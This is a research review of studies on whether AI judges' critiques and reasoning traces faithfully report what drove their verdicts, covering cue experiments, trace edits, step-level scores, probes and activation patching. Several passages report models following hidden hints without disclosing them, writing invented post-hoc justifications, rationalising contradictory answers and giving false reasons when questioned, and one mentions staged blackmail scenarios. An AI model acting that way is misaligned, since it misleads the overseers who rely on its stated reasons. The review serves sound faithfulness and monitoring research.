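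For factual answers, GPT-4o shifted by 30 points and Llama by 37, and neither ever mentioned the date. Gemma and Qwen mentioned it in 46% and 57% of their critiques and still shifted by 37 and 32 points, so mentioning a cue doesn't stop it from affecting the verdict.

It is harder to tell whether Gemma and Qwen were disclosing the influence, because these rates cover every critique, while the exam-question studies measure acknowledgment only where the cue changed the answer. Gemma judged 100 pairs twice and mentioned the date in about 92 of its 200 critiques. Its verdict flipped on at least 37 pairs, and the mentions could include all 74 critiques of those pairs or none of them.

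A critique can mention something that has little influence on the verdict. Gemma mentioned ethnicity labels in 25% of its critiques of factual answers and Qwen in 46%, yet the labels shifted their verdicts by only 0 and 3 points, respectively. A mention rate of zero is much easier to interpret, because if no critique mentions the date, then the critiques of the pairs whose verdicts flipped don't mention it either.

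The date can be relevant to a factual answer. Science from 1950 may be outdated, and a judge that can't check every fact could reasonably take that into account. This justifies the shift in verdicts better than it justifies leaving the date out of the critique, where a good reason for a verdict belongs. It also does little to explain why stories labelled 1950 lost.

All of these judges are old models by now. Newer critics that reason before giving a verdict may disclose more of what influenced it, as R1 did, but this would help readers only if they could see the reasoning.

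### What the judges had to write

The instructions in the appendix partly explain why the judges didn't mention the label, since a judge that followed them carefully would tend to leave it out. They told each judge to decide which response was better, "considering correctness and clarity", and to explain briefly why. A brief explanation has room for one or two points. The judges were also asked why the response was better rather than what influenced their decision, and a 2025 date would be a strange reason for a story to be better.

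Brevity can't be the whole explanation, though. Qwen had the same format for both tasks but mentioned the date in 57% of its critiques of factual answers and only 5% of its critiques of stories. More room doesn't guarantee disclosure either. In Young's replication, median trace length ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens across models, and Sonnet still found no adequate acknowledgment in about 30% of the cases where a hint had changed the answer. Neither judge study asked for a long critique, so it is unclear how much a longer one would have disclosed.

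The order of the output is a more serious limit. The judges had to fill in a "selected_response" field before a "reason" field, so nothing in the reason could have affected the choice. Gemini 2.5 Flash can write a reasoning trace before it answers, but the stated reason would still come after the choice.

The studies were therefore designed so that judges gave their reasons after choosing. Those reasons could still be accurate, since a judge can choose first and then correctly report why. But the two studies provide little evidence about critics that write the critique before the verdict. The exam-question experiments are better evidence, since those models reasoned before answering and still often didn't mention the cue. Tapwal and colleagues tested a format that makes the judge finalize its notes on the evidence before scoring anything, and also tested a fuller set of five labelling conditions.

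### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating omission as unfaithfulness. A model's computation involves an enormous number of operations, and any readable account has to leave most of them out. A text that omits a hint may therefore be incomplete without being unfaithful.

In the earlier example of the n³ − n proof, the critic reached its verdict because of the header "first-year student", before it looked for an objection. Suppose instead that the header only makes the critic look harder for mistakes, and it rejects the proof because it finds the gap in step 5. The critique is then faithful even though it doesn't mention the header, because the reason it states did produce the verdict. A test that only checks whether the critique mentions the header gives the same result in both cases.

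Zaman and Srivastava tried to separate them on exam questions. They took reasoning that followed a hint without mentioning it and replaced it with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one setting 60%, so the reasoning must often have been contributing something. They also split the hint's effect in two. Let x be the question and c the reasoning the model writes for it, let x′ be the question with the hint and c′ the reasoning the model writes then, and let p be the probability of the hinted answer. Then

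direct effect = average of p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c′) − p(x, c).

In the test for the indirect effect, the model sees the question without the hint, along with reasoning it wrote when the hint was present. If it now leans towards the hinted answer, the hint must be influencing it through that reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the three smaller models showed a clear indirect effect on all three sets of questions, which is good evidence that such reasoning often affects the answer.

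Their argument from repeated sampling is weaker. They drew 128 samples per question and estimated the chance that at least one out of k would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, this chance was close to 0.9 at k = 16. They take the rise with k as a sign that the model can report the influence but often compresses it away. However, the chance of at least one mention can't fall as k grows, whatever the cause. If each sample had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 samples would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. The curve stays nearly flat for some other hints, which they think indicates a different kind of failure, but a very low chance of mention would also produce a flat curve. The reader of a critique also normally gets one text rather than 16.

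An omission alone doesn't prove that a critique is unfaithful, because the hint may have affected the verdict indirectly, through the written reasoning. This defence is weak for the judges, since they wrote their reasons after the verdict. Even where the reasoning came first, the direct effect was often about as large as the indirect one, so much of the hint's influence didn't pass through the text.

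Some of the dispute is about what "faithful" means. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) includes completeness in its definition, so everything in the prompt that affects the answer must appear in the reasoning. By that standard, omitting a cue is a failure whenever the cue changes the answer. For someone reading a critique, it is more useful to ask whether the omitted influence would change their view of the verdict. Most of what happens inside a critic wouldn't. But a reader who sees a story criticised for its pacing will assume that it would have lost under any date, and for many of these pairs that assumption is wrong, however faithfulness is defined.

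Other evidence doesn't depend on omission. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) planted no cues. They asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, where one answer had to be yes and the other no. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always denied that the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, reasoning that they are in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually said no again, now arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In other cases, a model changed a film's release date to suit its answer.

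Such contradictions were systematic in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a reasoning trace. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question might change which facts a model recalls, but they think rationalisation is more likely. A critic has even more freedom to switch standards, because it can praise one answer for being detailed and another for being concise. Comparing the critiques from before and after swapping the answers' labels or order would expose this, but reading a single critique would not.

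### When the trace and the answer differ

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* found that models that follow a hint often mention it in the trace but not in the visible answer. The reverse occurred in only 0.5% of cases. The share of cases in which the hint appeared only in the trace was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B but 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

Much of this is again due to brevity, because many of the visible answers were a single letter, which leaves no room to mention a hint. GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned a hint in its visible answers, and when the hint was about the grading system, it almost always gave just the letter.

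The cases where a model gave reasons are more informative about critiques. Young read more than 60 cases closely. In one, on diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 noted in its trace that the medical facts supported option B, while the hint pointed to D. Its visible answer chose D and explained that diabetes dilutes the urine and so reduces mineral deposits on the catheter, an argument that appears nowhere in the trace. On the same question, Step-3.5-Flash justified D "according to the given information", without saying that this information was a supposedly stolen answer key. A reader of R1's answer would see a specific, technical reason but could not tell that the model had taken its answer from the hint.

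Asking the model afterwards what influenced it doesn't reliably help. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a sentence into the traces of three models as they listed, for example, the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The sentence told the model to avoid Einstein, either because his name had been co-opted by pseudo-scientists or because the model hated humans. Across 50 such lists, the insertion reduced how often the expected item appeared from more than 99% of the time to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason.

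The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing. The models gave the inserted reason in 14.2% to 70.9% of cases when it was mild, and in 1.0% to 17.9% when it was hatred of humans. Otherwise they offered new explanations, such as wanting a diversity of fields. The test is artificial because the inserted sentence wasn't the model's own. Still, the models usually gave a different reason from the one stated explicitly in the trace, especially when the real one would have looked bad.

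## Whether the written checks change the verdict

The experiments with cues test for influences that a critique leaves out. A critique can also describe checks that had no effect on the verdict. To look for such checks, researchers edit what a model has written, make it answer again from the edited text and see whether the answer changes. Most of these experiments use reasoning traces in which a model solves a mathematics or exam problem, so nearly all the checks are of the model's own work.

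### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four edits that later work still builds on. They had a model answer multiple-choice questions after writing a short trace, usually three to six sentences long. Then they made one of these changes:

- They cut the trace off after a given sentence and asked for the answer at that point.
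- They put a mistake into one sentence and had a model continue the trace from there.
- They reworded the beginning of the trace and continued from the new wording.
- They replaced the whole trace with a row of dots.

If the answer stays the same after a cut, it was probably already settled before the missing sentences. The dots test whether a model benefits just from having more tokens to compute over, and the rewording tests whether the exact phrasing carries information that a reader can't see.

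One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The original trace multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, the right answer. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the continued trace reached 6%, which wasn't among the options, and the model chose 4.67%. The altered sentence had clearly affected the answer.

The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Putting dots in place of the trace gave no gain in accuracy, and rewording the trace made almost no difference. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion, probably because the larger model could answer more of the questions without written reasoning. If critics behave similarly, their written checks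 will matter most on work that they can't judge without them.

These models are long out of date, but the tests are still in use. *CASE* (2026) replaces reasoning traces with dots on 500 questions and counts a larger share of changed answers as greater faithfulness. That is too generous, because an answer can depend on a trace that misdescribes how the model reached it. Lanham and colleagues warned that reasoning which affects the answer may still be unfaithful, and that they had no independent access to the model's real reasoning. An unchanged answer after an inserted mistake is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the model ignored the text or that it noticed the mistake and recovered.

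Tests on the whole trace also reveal little about any particular check. As *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) points out, they can show that an answer depends on the trace without showing how much it depends on each step.

### A score for each step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, proposed the True-Thinking Score, a measure for single steps, and extended it to newer models in a May 2026 revision. They treat each sentence as a step. To score a step s, they keep the question and everything before s, remove everything after it, and add the words "The final result is". They then measure the probability the model gives to y*, the answer it reached with its full trace.

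Next they make a corrupted copy of the step, s′, by shifting its numbers by up to 3 in either direction. If the step contains no numbers, they delete it. Let C be the steps before s as the model wrote them, C′ the same steps with their numbers shifted, and p the probability of y*. Then

necessity = p(C, s) − p(C, s′)

sufficiency = p(C′, s) − p(C′, s′)

True-Thinking Score = (|necessity| + |sufficiency|) / 2.

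The score needs both parts because traces repeat calculations. If a trace works out the same result twice, corrupting the second calculation will do little damage, since the model can still use the first. Necessity would then be close to zero even if the model was using the second calculation. Corrupting the earlier steps as well prevents the model from relying on the first calculation instead.

Suppose corrupting a step lowers the model's confidence from 0.97 to 0.96 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are corrupted. Necessity is 0.01 and sufficiency is 0.30, so the score is (0.01 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.155. The step would look almost useless if we measured only necessity. The score uses absolute values because a step can also push the model away from its eventual answer, and Zhao and colleagues want to measure its influence in either direction.

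They call a step "decorative" if it has minimal influence, which in their main count means a score of at most 0.005. At that score, the two changes in confidence add up to no more than one percentage point. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative by this measure, as were about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. High scores are rare. When an older 7-billion-parameter model solved problems from AIME, a harder competition, the average score was about 0.03 and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

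Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one trace, a model calculates the side of an octagon as 10√2 − 10, or about 4.142, and rounds this to 4.14. It then writes that it will compute the value more accurately, gets 4.1421356, and gives 4.14 again. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005.

Another experiment gives stronger evidence that models can ignore their own checks. Zhao and colleagues corrupted the steps before a correct self-check, so that the earlier text pointed to a wrong answer and the check to the right one. They collected cases where the model followed the earlier text, then steered the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations as it processed the check. The vector was the average activation at high-scoring steps minus the average at low-scoring ones. At the layer where it worked best, steering recovered the right answer in about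 51% of these cases, which means many of the checks contained information the model could have used but didn't. The figure doesn't show how often models fail to use their checks, because the experiment steered only cases where that had already happened.

The steering vector outperformed a random vector more clearly in some tests than in others. On one set of competition problems, a Qwen model had resisted certain corrupted steps. The steering vector made it follow them in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random vector of the same size. Making a model disregard a corrupted step was easier. On AIME, the steering vector did this in 91% of cases for a small Nemotron model, but a random vector did it in 77%.

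### Removing the low-scoring steps

If low-scoring steps don't affect the answer, a model should be about as accurate without them. Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from traces by Nemotron3-Super-120B and had the model answer from the rest. The model kept most of its accuracy, but its accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps instead.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the remaining steps may state results that the model could reach only by writing the removed ones. For example, if one sentence calculates 6 × 7 = 42 and a later one begins "since the area is 42", a reader doesn't need the first sentence, even though the model may have needed to write it to get 42.

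A training experiment partly answers this objection, because the model had to write new traces. Zhao and colleagues trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 shortened traces and tested it on problems it hadn't seen. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its average trace fell from 732 tokens to 488. This is a reduction of one third. The abstract gives it as 66%, which is roughly the share of the trace that remained. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, the average trace fell by 20%, from 349 tokens to 279, and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. A gain that large suggests the training changed something besides length, perhaps how the model presented its answers. Still, after training on shorter traces, the model evidently didn't need about a third of the text it had been writing on MATH.

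### Where written checks do work

In other experiments, models find real errors by checking and then use the correction. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) split 1,260 traces into short steps and had language models label how the steps relate, for example whether one derives from, verifies or contradicts another. Earlier studies had mostly examined checks of a finished solution, which usually end by restating the answer. Lee and colleagues found that checks in the middle of the reasoning were about three times as common, at 19.1 per trace, compared with 6.1 for checks of the final answer.

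When such a check led to an explicit correction, the corrected step was right 84% of the time, compared with 64% for the original. The corrected steps contributed to a correct final answer in 20% of cases, compared with 5% for the originals. The corrections helped overall, although most of the original steps were already right.

Even short remarks gave some indication of whether a step was correct. Steps were correct 78% of the time when the model followed them with approval, such as "looks good", compared with 66% when it doubted them and 46% when it rejected them. Approval in a trace therefore gives a reader some reason to trust the step, though more than a fifth of the approved steps were wrong.

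All of this comes from the wording of the traces. When a later sentence uses a corrected number, *ReasoningFlow* links that sentence to the correction, but the model might have used that number anyway. Lee and colleagues compared their links with a causal measure, which blocks a model's access to one step and records how much the prediction of a later step changes. The causal measure predicted the links no better than choosing the nearest earlier steps did. Either the text reflects the model's computation poorly or the causal measure is noisy, and the comparison can't show which.

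Recent models also fail to use some of what their checks find. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 400 rebus puzzles, where pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for a word or phrase, and tracked the candidate answers and evidence in each trace. Depending on the model, the later reasoning left out 7.7% to 60.2% of the improvements that a trace had reached. Of the traces that explicitly noted a conflict between a candidate and the evidence, 32.7% to 66.9% contained no effective revision afterwards. Every model's final answers were still more accurate than its initial ones, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. A critic that behaved the same way would sometimes write down a real problem without changing its verdict.

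### A check that passes

A low True-Thinking Score is hard to interpret, mainly because a genuine check also scores near zero if it passes. Someone who looks at the fuel gauge before a long drive and finds the tank full will set off just as they would have without looking, but if the tank had been empty, they would have refuelled first.

The n³ − n proof shows that a critic can perform a check even when the sentence reporting it barely affects the verdict. Suppose a critic accepts version P, the repaired proof in which 12 replaces 24, with probability 0.97. Its critique includes the sentence "One of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3, so step 2 holds." Corrupting this sentence lowers the probability of acceptance to 0.96, and makes no difference when the rest of the critique is also corrupted. The sentence's score is (0.01 + 0) / 2 = 0.005, low enough to count as decorative.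 Suppose also that the critic would reject P₂, the copy with a false step 2, with probability 0.95. It rejects P with probability only 0.03, so the difference is 0.92, which means that the critic does check step 2 by the definition of a performed check.

A high True-Thinking Score can mislead in the other direction. The score measures whether the verdict depends on the text of a check, but a critic has performed the check only if the verdict depends on the thing checked. Suppose a critic is biased against first-year students and writes "step 2 does not follow" whatever step 2 contains. If it accepts the proof once that sentence is removed, the sentence has a large effect on the verdict. But the critic would have written the same sentence about both P and P₂, so it hasn't checked anything.

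Corrupting a passing check also doesn't turn it into a failing one. If "6 × 7 = 42, which matches" becomes "6 × 7 = 44, which matches", the equation is false but the check still reports a match. If the check had really failed, the model would have noted the mismatch and gone back to find the cause. It can't do that in this test because it must answer immediately. A model that sensibly disregards the false equation because the earlier steps are sound gets the same low score as a model that never uses its checks.

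The sufficiency half of the score is supposed to deal with redundancy, but it helps little when a check covers only one detail. Confirming that 6 × 7 = 42 can't lead to the right answer when every other number in the trace is wrong. Only a check that recomputes the final result could do that. The steering experiment is better evidence of ignored checks than the low scores are, because its checks did contain enough to reach the right answer.

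Early steps in a trace can also score low because the model is still unlikely to produce the answer. If the model would give y* a 2% probability after step 5 of 50, with or without an error in that step, then step 5 scores zero even if the rest of the solution depends on it. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps score higher on average, which fits this explanation.

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that checks can matter even though most change nothing. GPT-5 classified the places where four models rechecked an earlier result while solving mathematics problems, and about 85% to 95% of these rechecks only confirmed the result. In a collection of 10,000 rechecks from other problems, GPT-5 labelled only about 70% as unnecessary. In both sets, a typical recheck would probably get a very low True-Thinking Score.

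Long and colleagues then stopped three models from rechecking. Whenever a model began a recheck, they inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. Traces became 11% to 13% shorter, and the reported average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points. The plain averages of the five test sets give slightly different drops, of 1.2 to 2.3 points, but accuracy fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and test set. Part of the loss may come from the inserted sentence, which tells the model that a possibly wrong result is right. More likely, most of it comes from losing the small share of rechecks that would have found an error.

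They also tried suppressing a recheck only if more than 80% of the 30 most similar past rechecks had been unnecessary. Accuracy then changed by between −0.9 and +0.6 points, so it is partly predictable which checks will turn out to be redundant. (The abstract credits this selective method with saving up to 20.3% of tokens. In the results, that figure belongs to suppressing every recheck, and the selective method saved at most 16.8%.)

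Some low-scoring checks are surely empty, and the training experiment suggests that much of a typical trace is unnecessary, so none of this shows that most low-scoring checks are genuine. But the score can't distinguish empty checks from genuine ones that passed. For a critic, this problem is worst when the work is sound, because then every genuine check passes, and a careful critic and a careless one could both write pages of text that score near zero. When a critic rejects the work, a single fatal objection may decide the verdict, and most of the other checks will again score near zero.

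A more informative test is to change what the critic is supposed to be checking. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aha Moment Revisited*, did a crude version of this with small models that process both images and text. Each model wrote four or eight answers to a question about a picture, then picked the best of them either with or without the picture. In one of the two test sets, the pictures were mostly geometry diagrams. Across 20 comparisons, which varied the model, test set and number of answers, the picks were more accurate without the picture in ten, more accurate with it in nine, and tied in one. If a model chooses about as well without the picture, any claim to have checked the answer against it deserves little trust. However, the answers may have described the picture well enough for the model to choose without seeing it, and the prompt had the model name its choice before giving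 a reason.

### Text that no model would have written

Edits can also have small effects because the edited text is strange. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a model simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checks the result. The edit shifts the numbers in the check, which turns a squared sine into a fifth power and makes the equations nonsensical. The model's confidence in cot x barely changed, but a person who had just read a clean derivation would probably ignore such a line too.

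In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resample the reasoning trace instead of editing it. They cut the trace just before a sentence of interest and have the model write the rest many times. They then measure the effect of the sentence's idea by comparing continuations that contain it with ones that don't, all written by the model itself. In decision-making tasks, artificial edits had small and unstable effects compared with resampling. Some steps that look decorative under editing may therefore have more influence than the edits reveal.

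Resampling also shows that the model may write a deleted step again later. If a critic's paragraph on step 2 is deleted but the critic checks step 2 again a page later, the deletion will seem to have had no effect. Macar and colleagues therefore count how many times they must resample the text before an idea stops coming back, and measure the idea's effect only once it is gone.

But more natural methods don't always find a bigger influence. In staged scenarios where models resort to blackmail, resampling showed that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on the decision. Zhao and colleagues also repeated their scoring on common-sense questions. GPT-5 wrote plausible false versions of each step, for example that train stations, not bookstores, are designed to sell books and periodicals. Most steps still scored low and a few scored high, so garbled numbers can't be the whole explanation.

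### The same tests on critics of other people's work

A model checking its own solution has already committed to an answer, and may have worked it out before it began to write. A critic reading someone else's work is in a different position, and far fewer experiments have studied critics.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, studied critics that write a paragraph on each step of a mathematical solution before giving a verdict. When Qwen3-8B wrongly accepted a step, its paragraph tended to repeat the step's calculation rather than redo it. For example, it accepted a solution that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, when the correct result is x + 59. When it wrongly rejected a step, it tended to treat a matter of presentation as an error. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the critic was leaning towards a verdict before it began the paragraph,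 and found that they could make it stricter by altering its activations at the preceding line break. After this change, it recalculated the expression in the example and found the error. These examples were selected, but they suggest checking whether each paragraph of a long critique contains any working that isn't already in the submission.

A critic can write down the right evidence and still not act on it. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a factual claim and then ruled on it, with the option of ruling that the evidence conflicted. When the evidence did conflict, judges sometimes ruled for one side anyway, and in most of those cases they had listed evidence for the other side. Two open-weight judges had done so less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. A judge may reasonably give little weight to some of the evidence it lists, but these lists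 usually contained grounds for a different ruling.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compares judges that write a detailed explanation before their verdict with the same judges giving only the verdict. Without the explanation, verdicts mostly became less consistent, especially among weaker models. On the harder comparisons, inconsistency rose by 52% for Qwen3-30B, while DeepSeek-V3 and a few other strong judges held steady or improved slightly. Lanham and colleagues similarly found that the text matters less for models that can do the task without it. However, a judge can be consistent without being accurate, for example by always preferring the tidier answer.

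The closest thing to a text-editing test on a critic comes from Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*. The critic, LLaDA-8B, receives a factual claim with evidence, and returns a verdict of "true" or "false" with a short justification. It is a diffusion model, which fills in all parts of its output over many rounds instead of writing from left to right. This let Devasier fix one part of the output and have the model complete the rest. The experiment had two stages:

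1. Devasier fixed the wrong verdict in place and let the model write a justification for it. In 56% of cases it defended the wrong verdict, usually with faulty logic and sometimes with invented facts. In the other 44% it wrote a justification that supported the right verdict instead.
2. Devasier then fixed these justifications in place, hid words such as "true" and "false", and let the model choose the verdict.

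The model normally scored about 86%, but it scored 57.3% with these justifications and 97.1% with justifications by human fact-checkers. The verdict therefore depended strongly on the text, even though the model, when left alone, settled on a verdict within the first few rounds, long before the justification was complete. A critic can settle on a verdict early and still change it because of what it writes next. When Devasier held back the verdict until 90% of the justification was in place, accuracy fell to 71.9%, because errors in the justification overrode correct verdicts.

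The justifications were only about 48 tokens long, the evidence came with the claim, and few critics in use are diffusion models. The human justifications may also have revealed the verdict even with the telltale words hidden. Because Devasier replaced whole justifications, the experiment can't show whether any single check in a long critique would change the verdict.

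## What the model's internal activity shows about its verdict

Editing a critique can show whether the verdict depends on the text, but it can't easily distinguish a real check that found no error from one that checked nothing, because the verdict stays the same in both cases. Researchers who have a model's weights can look at its activations instead. If they can read the verdict from the activations near the start of the critique, the rest of the critique may have contributed little to it.

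### Reading the answer early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured how early in a reasoning trace a model's final answer becomes readable. They gave DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B multiple-choice questions with four options and cut each trace at many points. At each cut they tried to predict the answer that the model would eventually give, right or wrong, by three methods:

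- A probe, which is a small trained classifier, read the model's activations up to the cut.
- Forced answering made the model choose A, B, C or D on the spot, much as Lanham and colleagues had done.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text up to the cut. It named the answer that the text pointed to, or replied "N/A" if there wasn't one yet.

If the probe is right long before the monitor, the activations contain an answer that isn't yet apparent from the text. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning written during that gap "performative". Ordinary probes, which read the activations at a single token, did little better than chance, so the researchers used a probe that combines the activations at all tokens so far, with a learned weight for each.

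The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux and mostly required recall. On these, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the first step, while the monitor reached similar accuracy later. The harder questions came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that take several steps to solve. On these, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together.

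The researchers measured the contrast by comparing how steeply the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace. For R1, the average difference in slope was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker.

These figures compare how fast accuracy improves, not accuracy itself. Suppose a probe improves from 80% to 95% over a whole trace while the monitor improves from 40% to 95%. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.55, so the difference is 0.40. If the probe stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout, the difference would be zero. R1's 0.012 therefore means that the probe and the monitor improved at about the same rate, not that the text contained everything the probe could read.

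One of the easy questions asked what the term "New World Order" meant. Before R1 had written anything, the probe gave R1's eventual answer a probability of over 90%. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probability didn't change.

This may not be theatre, even if it looks like it, because someone who is 90% sure of an answer can still have good reason to go through the alternatives. On another question, about what the line "print tuple[0]" would output in Python 3, the probe's top answer was at first the one that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 discussed the options. At step 38 R1 began discussing the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. (In Python 3 the line is a syntax error.) A reader who relied on the probe's confidence at step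 37 could have wrongly dismissed the remaining steps as performance.

Boppana and colleagues also tried stopping R1 once the probe's confidence reached a set threshold, and taking the probe's answer. On the easy questions, a 95% threshold saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. Similarly, when Long and colleagues suppressed rechecks, they found that most rechecks changed nothing, but a few mattered.

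Model size also mattered. On the easy questions, the probe could read the answer of the full 671-billion-parameter R1 almost at once. For a version with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

If critics behave the same way, strong critics are most likely to decide before writing the critique when the case is easy, such as a proof with a glaring gap. With a subtle proof, the verdict would develop during the writing, as the answer does on a GPQA question. This is a guess, because these models were answering questions, not reviewing work. A verdict that can be read early can also still change. In Devasier's experiment, LLaDA-8B settled on a verdict within a few rounds, but faulty text in the justification could still overturn it.

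### Expressions of doubt

If a model's reasoning is only a performance, its expressions of doubt might be too. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini to search R1's traces on the easy questions for steps where the text backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realisation. They then picked out the 215 of 522 traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout.

In these steadily confident traces, 2.0% of the steps were changes of course, compared with 4.5% in the others, so written doubt is associated with internal uncertainty. The abstract's claim that such steps appear "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief is too strong, because a steadily confident trace of 100 steps would still contain two of them on average. Difficulty may also explain some of the difference, since a hard question can make both the probe's readings and the text waver without either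 causing the other.

The link is much less clear for individual steps. If remarks like "wait, that's wrong" marked the moment when the answer changed, they would appear near jumps in the probe's reading. The researchers counted a jump when the probability of the leading answer changed by 20% between consecutive steps, and looked for remarks within ten steps of it. For R1 on easy questions, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a jump, as though the model had changed its answer before writing them. This pattern disappeared on hard questions. For GPT-OSS, the remarks tended to come before the jumps. The results varied substantially with the window length and threshold.

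So several changes of mind in a critique are some evidence that the verdict was still open while the critic was writing. But a particular "on second thoughts" doesn't reliably show where the verdict changed.

### Better answers in the activations than in the verdicts

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) applied probes to critics themselves. Their main panel was 50 open-weight judges that pick the better of two answers. They began with the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, which pairs each good answer with a worse one that looks better. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results to cancel out any preference for the first or second position.

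| Source of the preference | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| The judges' verdicts | 0.456 |
| A classifier that sees only length | 0.80 |
| Probe on the judges' activations | 0.846 |
| Probe with surface features removed | 0.686 |
| The same, trained on shuffled labels | 0.507 |

The verdicts were worse than chance, although the same judges reached a median of 0.89 on LLMBar's easy pairs. A probe on the same activations was right almost 85% of the time. Much of the probe's success could come from length, since the shorter answer is usually the better one in this set. Mukherjee and Sitaram used regression to remove the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before training the probe, and it still scored 0.686. On a subset balanced for length, a probe scored 0.684 and the verdicts scored 0.482.

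The lower figure is the better estimate of how much information about quality the activations contain, but it may still be too high, because the regression can remove only the features that the researchers measured. The probe also had an advantage over the judges because it learned from human labels on the same benchmark. With equal numbers of labels, light fine-tuning raised the judges' accuracy on LLMBar from 0.437 to 0.881, while a probe reached 0.774. Part of the original gap between the probe and the judges may therefore exist because the judges had not been given the benchmark's criteria for a better response.

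Elsewhere the gap was often small. On JudgeBench, the test of difficult comparisons, the verdicts scored 0.545 and the probe 0.548. Across eight benchmarks, the probe's gain over the judges' verdicts tended to be larger where length alone better predicted the human label, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The probe gave no clear advantage on two tasks where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. So when a critic gives a wrong verdict, its activations sometimes contain information about the flaw that the verdict doesn't reflect, mostly where the work's appearance is misleading. The activations added little to the verdicts on comparisons that were simply hard.

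### Where in the network the verdict forms

A language model computes each token in a stack of layers, and each layer modifies the activations it receives from the one below. Activation patching can locate the layers that settle a verdict. With the n³ − n proof, it would work like this:

1. Run the critic on P, the valid version, and save its activations at every layer.
2. Run it on P₂, the copy with a false step 2, which it rejects.
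3. Run it on P₂ again, but at one chosen layer swap in the saved activations from P and let the remaining layers finish.
4. If the critic now accepts, the activations at that layer were enough to decide the verdict.

Mukherjee and Sitaram patched 41 judges, and the swap first reliably changed the verdict at a median of 58% of the way through the layers. They also used a "lens", which applies the network's final output step to an intermediate layer as though the computation had ended there. The lens first showed the final verdict at about 91%. In a network of 50 layers, that would be layer 29 for patching and layer 45 for the lens. Between those layers, the activations can already contain the information that decides the verdict, in a form that later layers can use but the lens can't decode. These figures are approximate because the researchers tested only ten depths, on a small sample of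 pairs per judge.

The 58% figure refers to depth in the network, not position in the critique. The model goes through all its layers for every token it writes, so a 1,000-token critique takes 1,000 passes. Patching at the verdict shows what happens during one of those passes, but it can't show whether the outcome had been settled 900 tokens earlier. To find that out, researchers have to take readings at many points along the text, as Boppana and colleagues did.

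Researchers can also trace a bias to its source by intervening on the activations. Disabling a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, reduced the judges' bias towards a position by 33% to 54%, while disabling random heads reduced it by about 3%. Disabling heads picked out on one benchmark also reduced the bias on other benchmarks by 51%.

The researchers found a direction in each judge's activations that tracks answer length. Removing it changed the length bias from 0.41 to −0.11 on their measure. Agreement with human labels didn't improve, so the bias wasn't simply masking a sound judgment.

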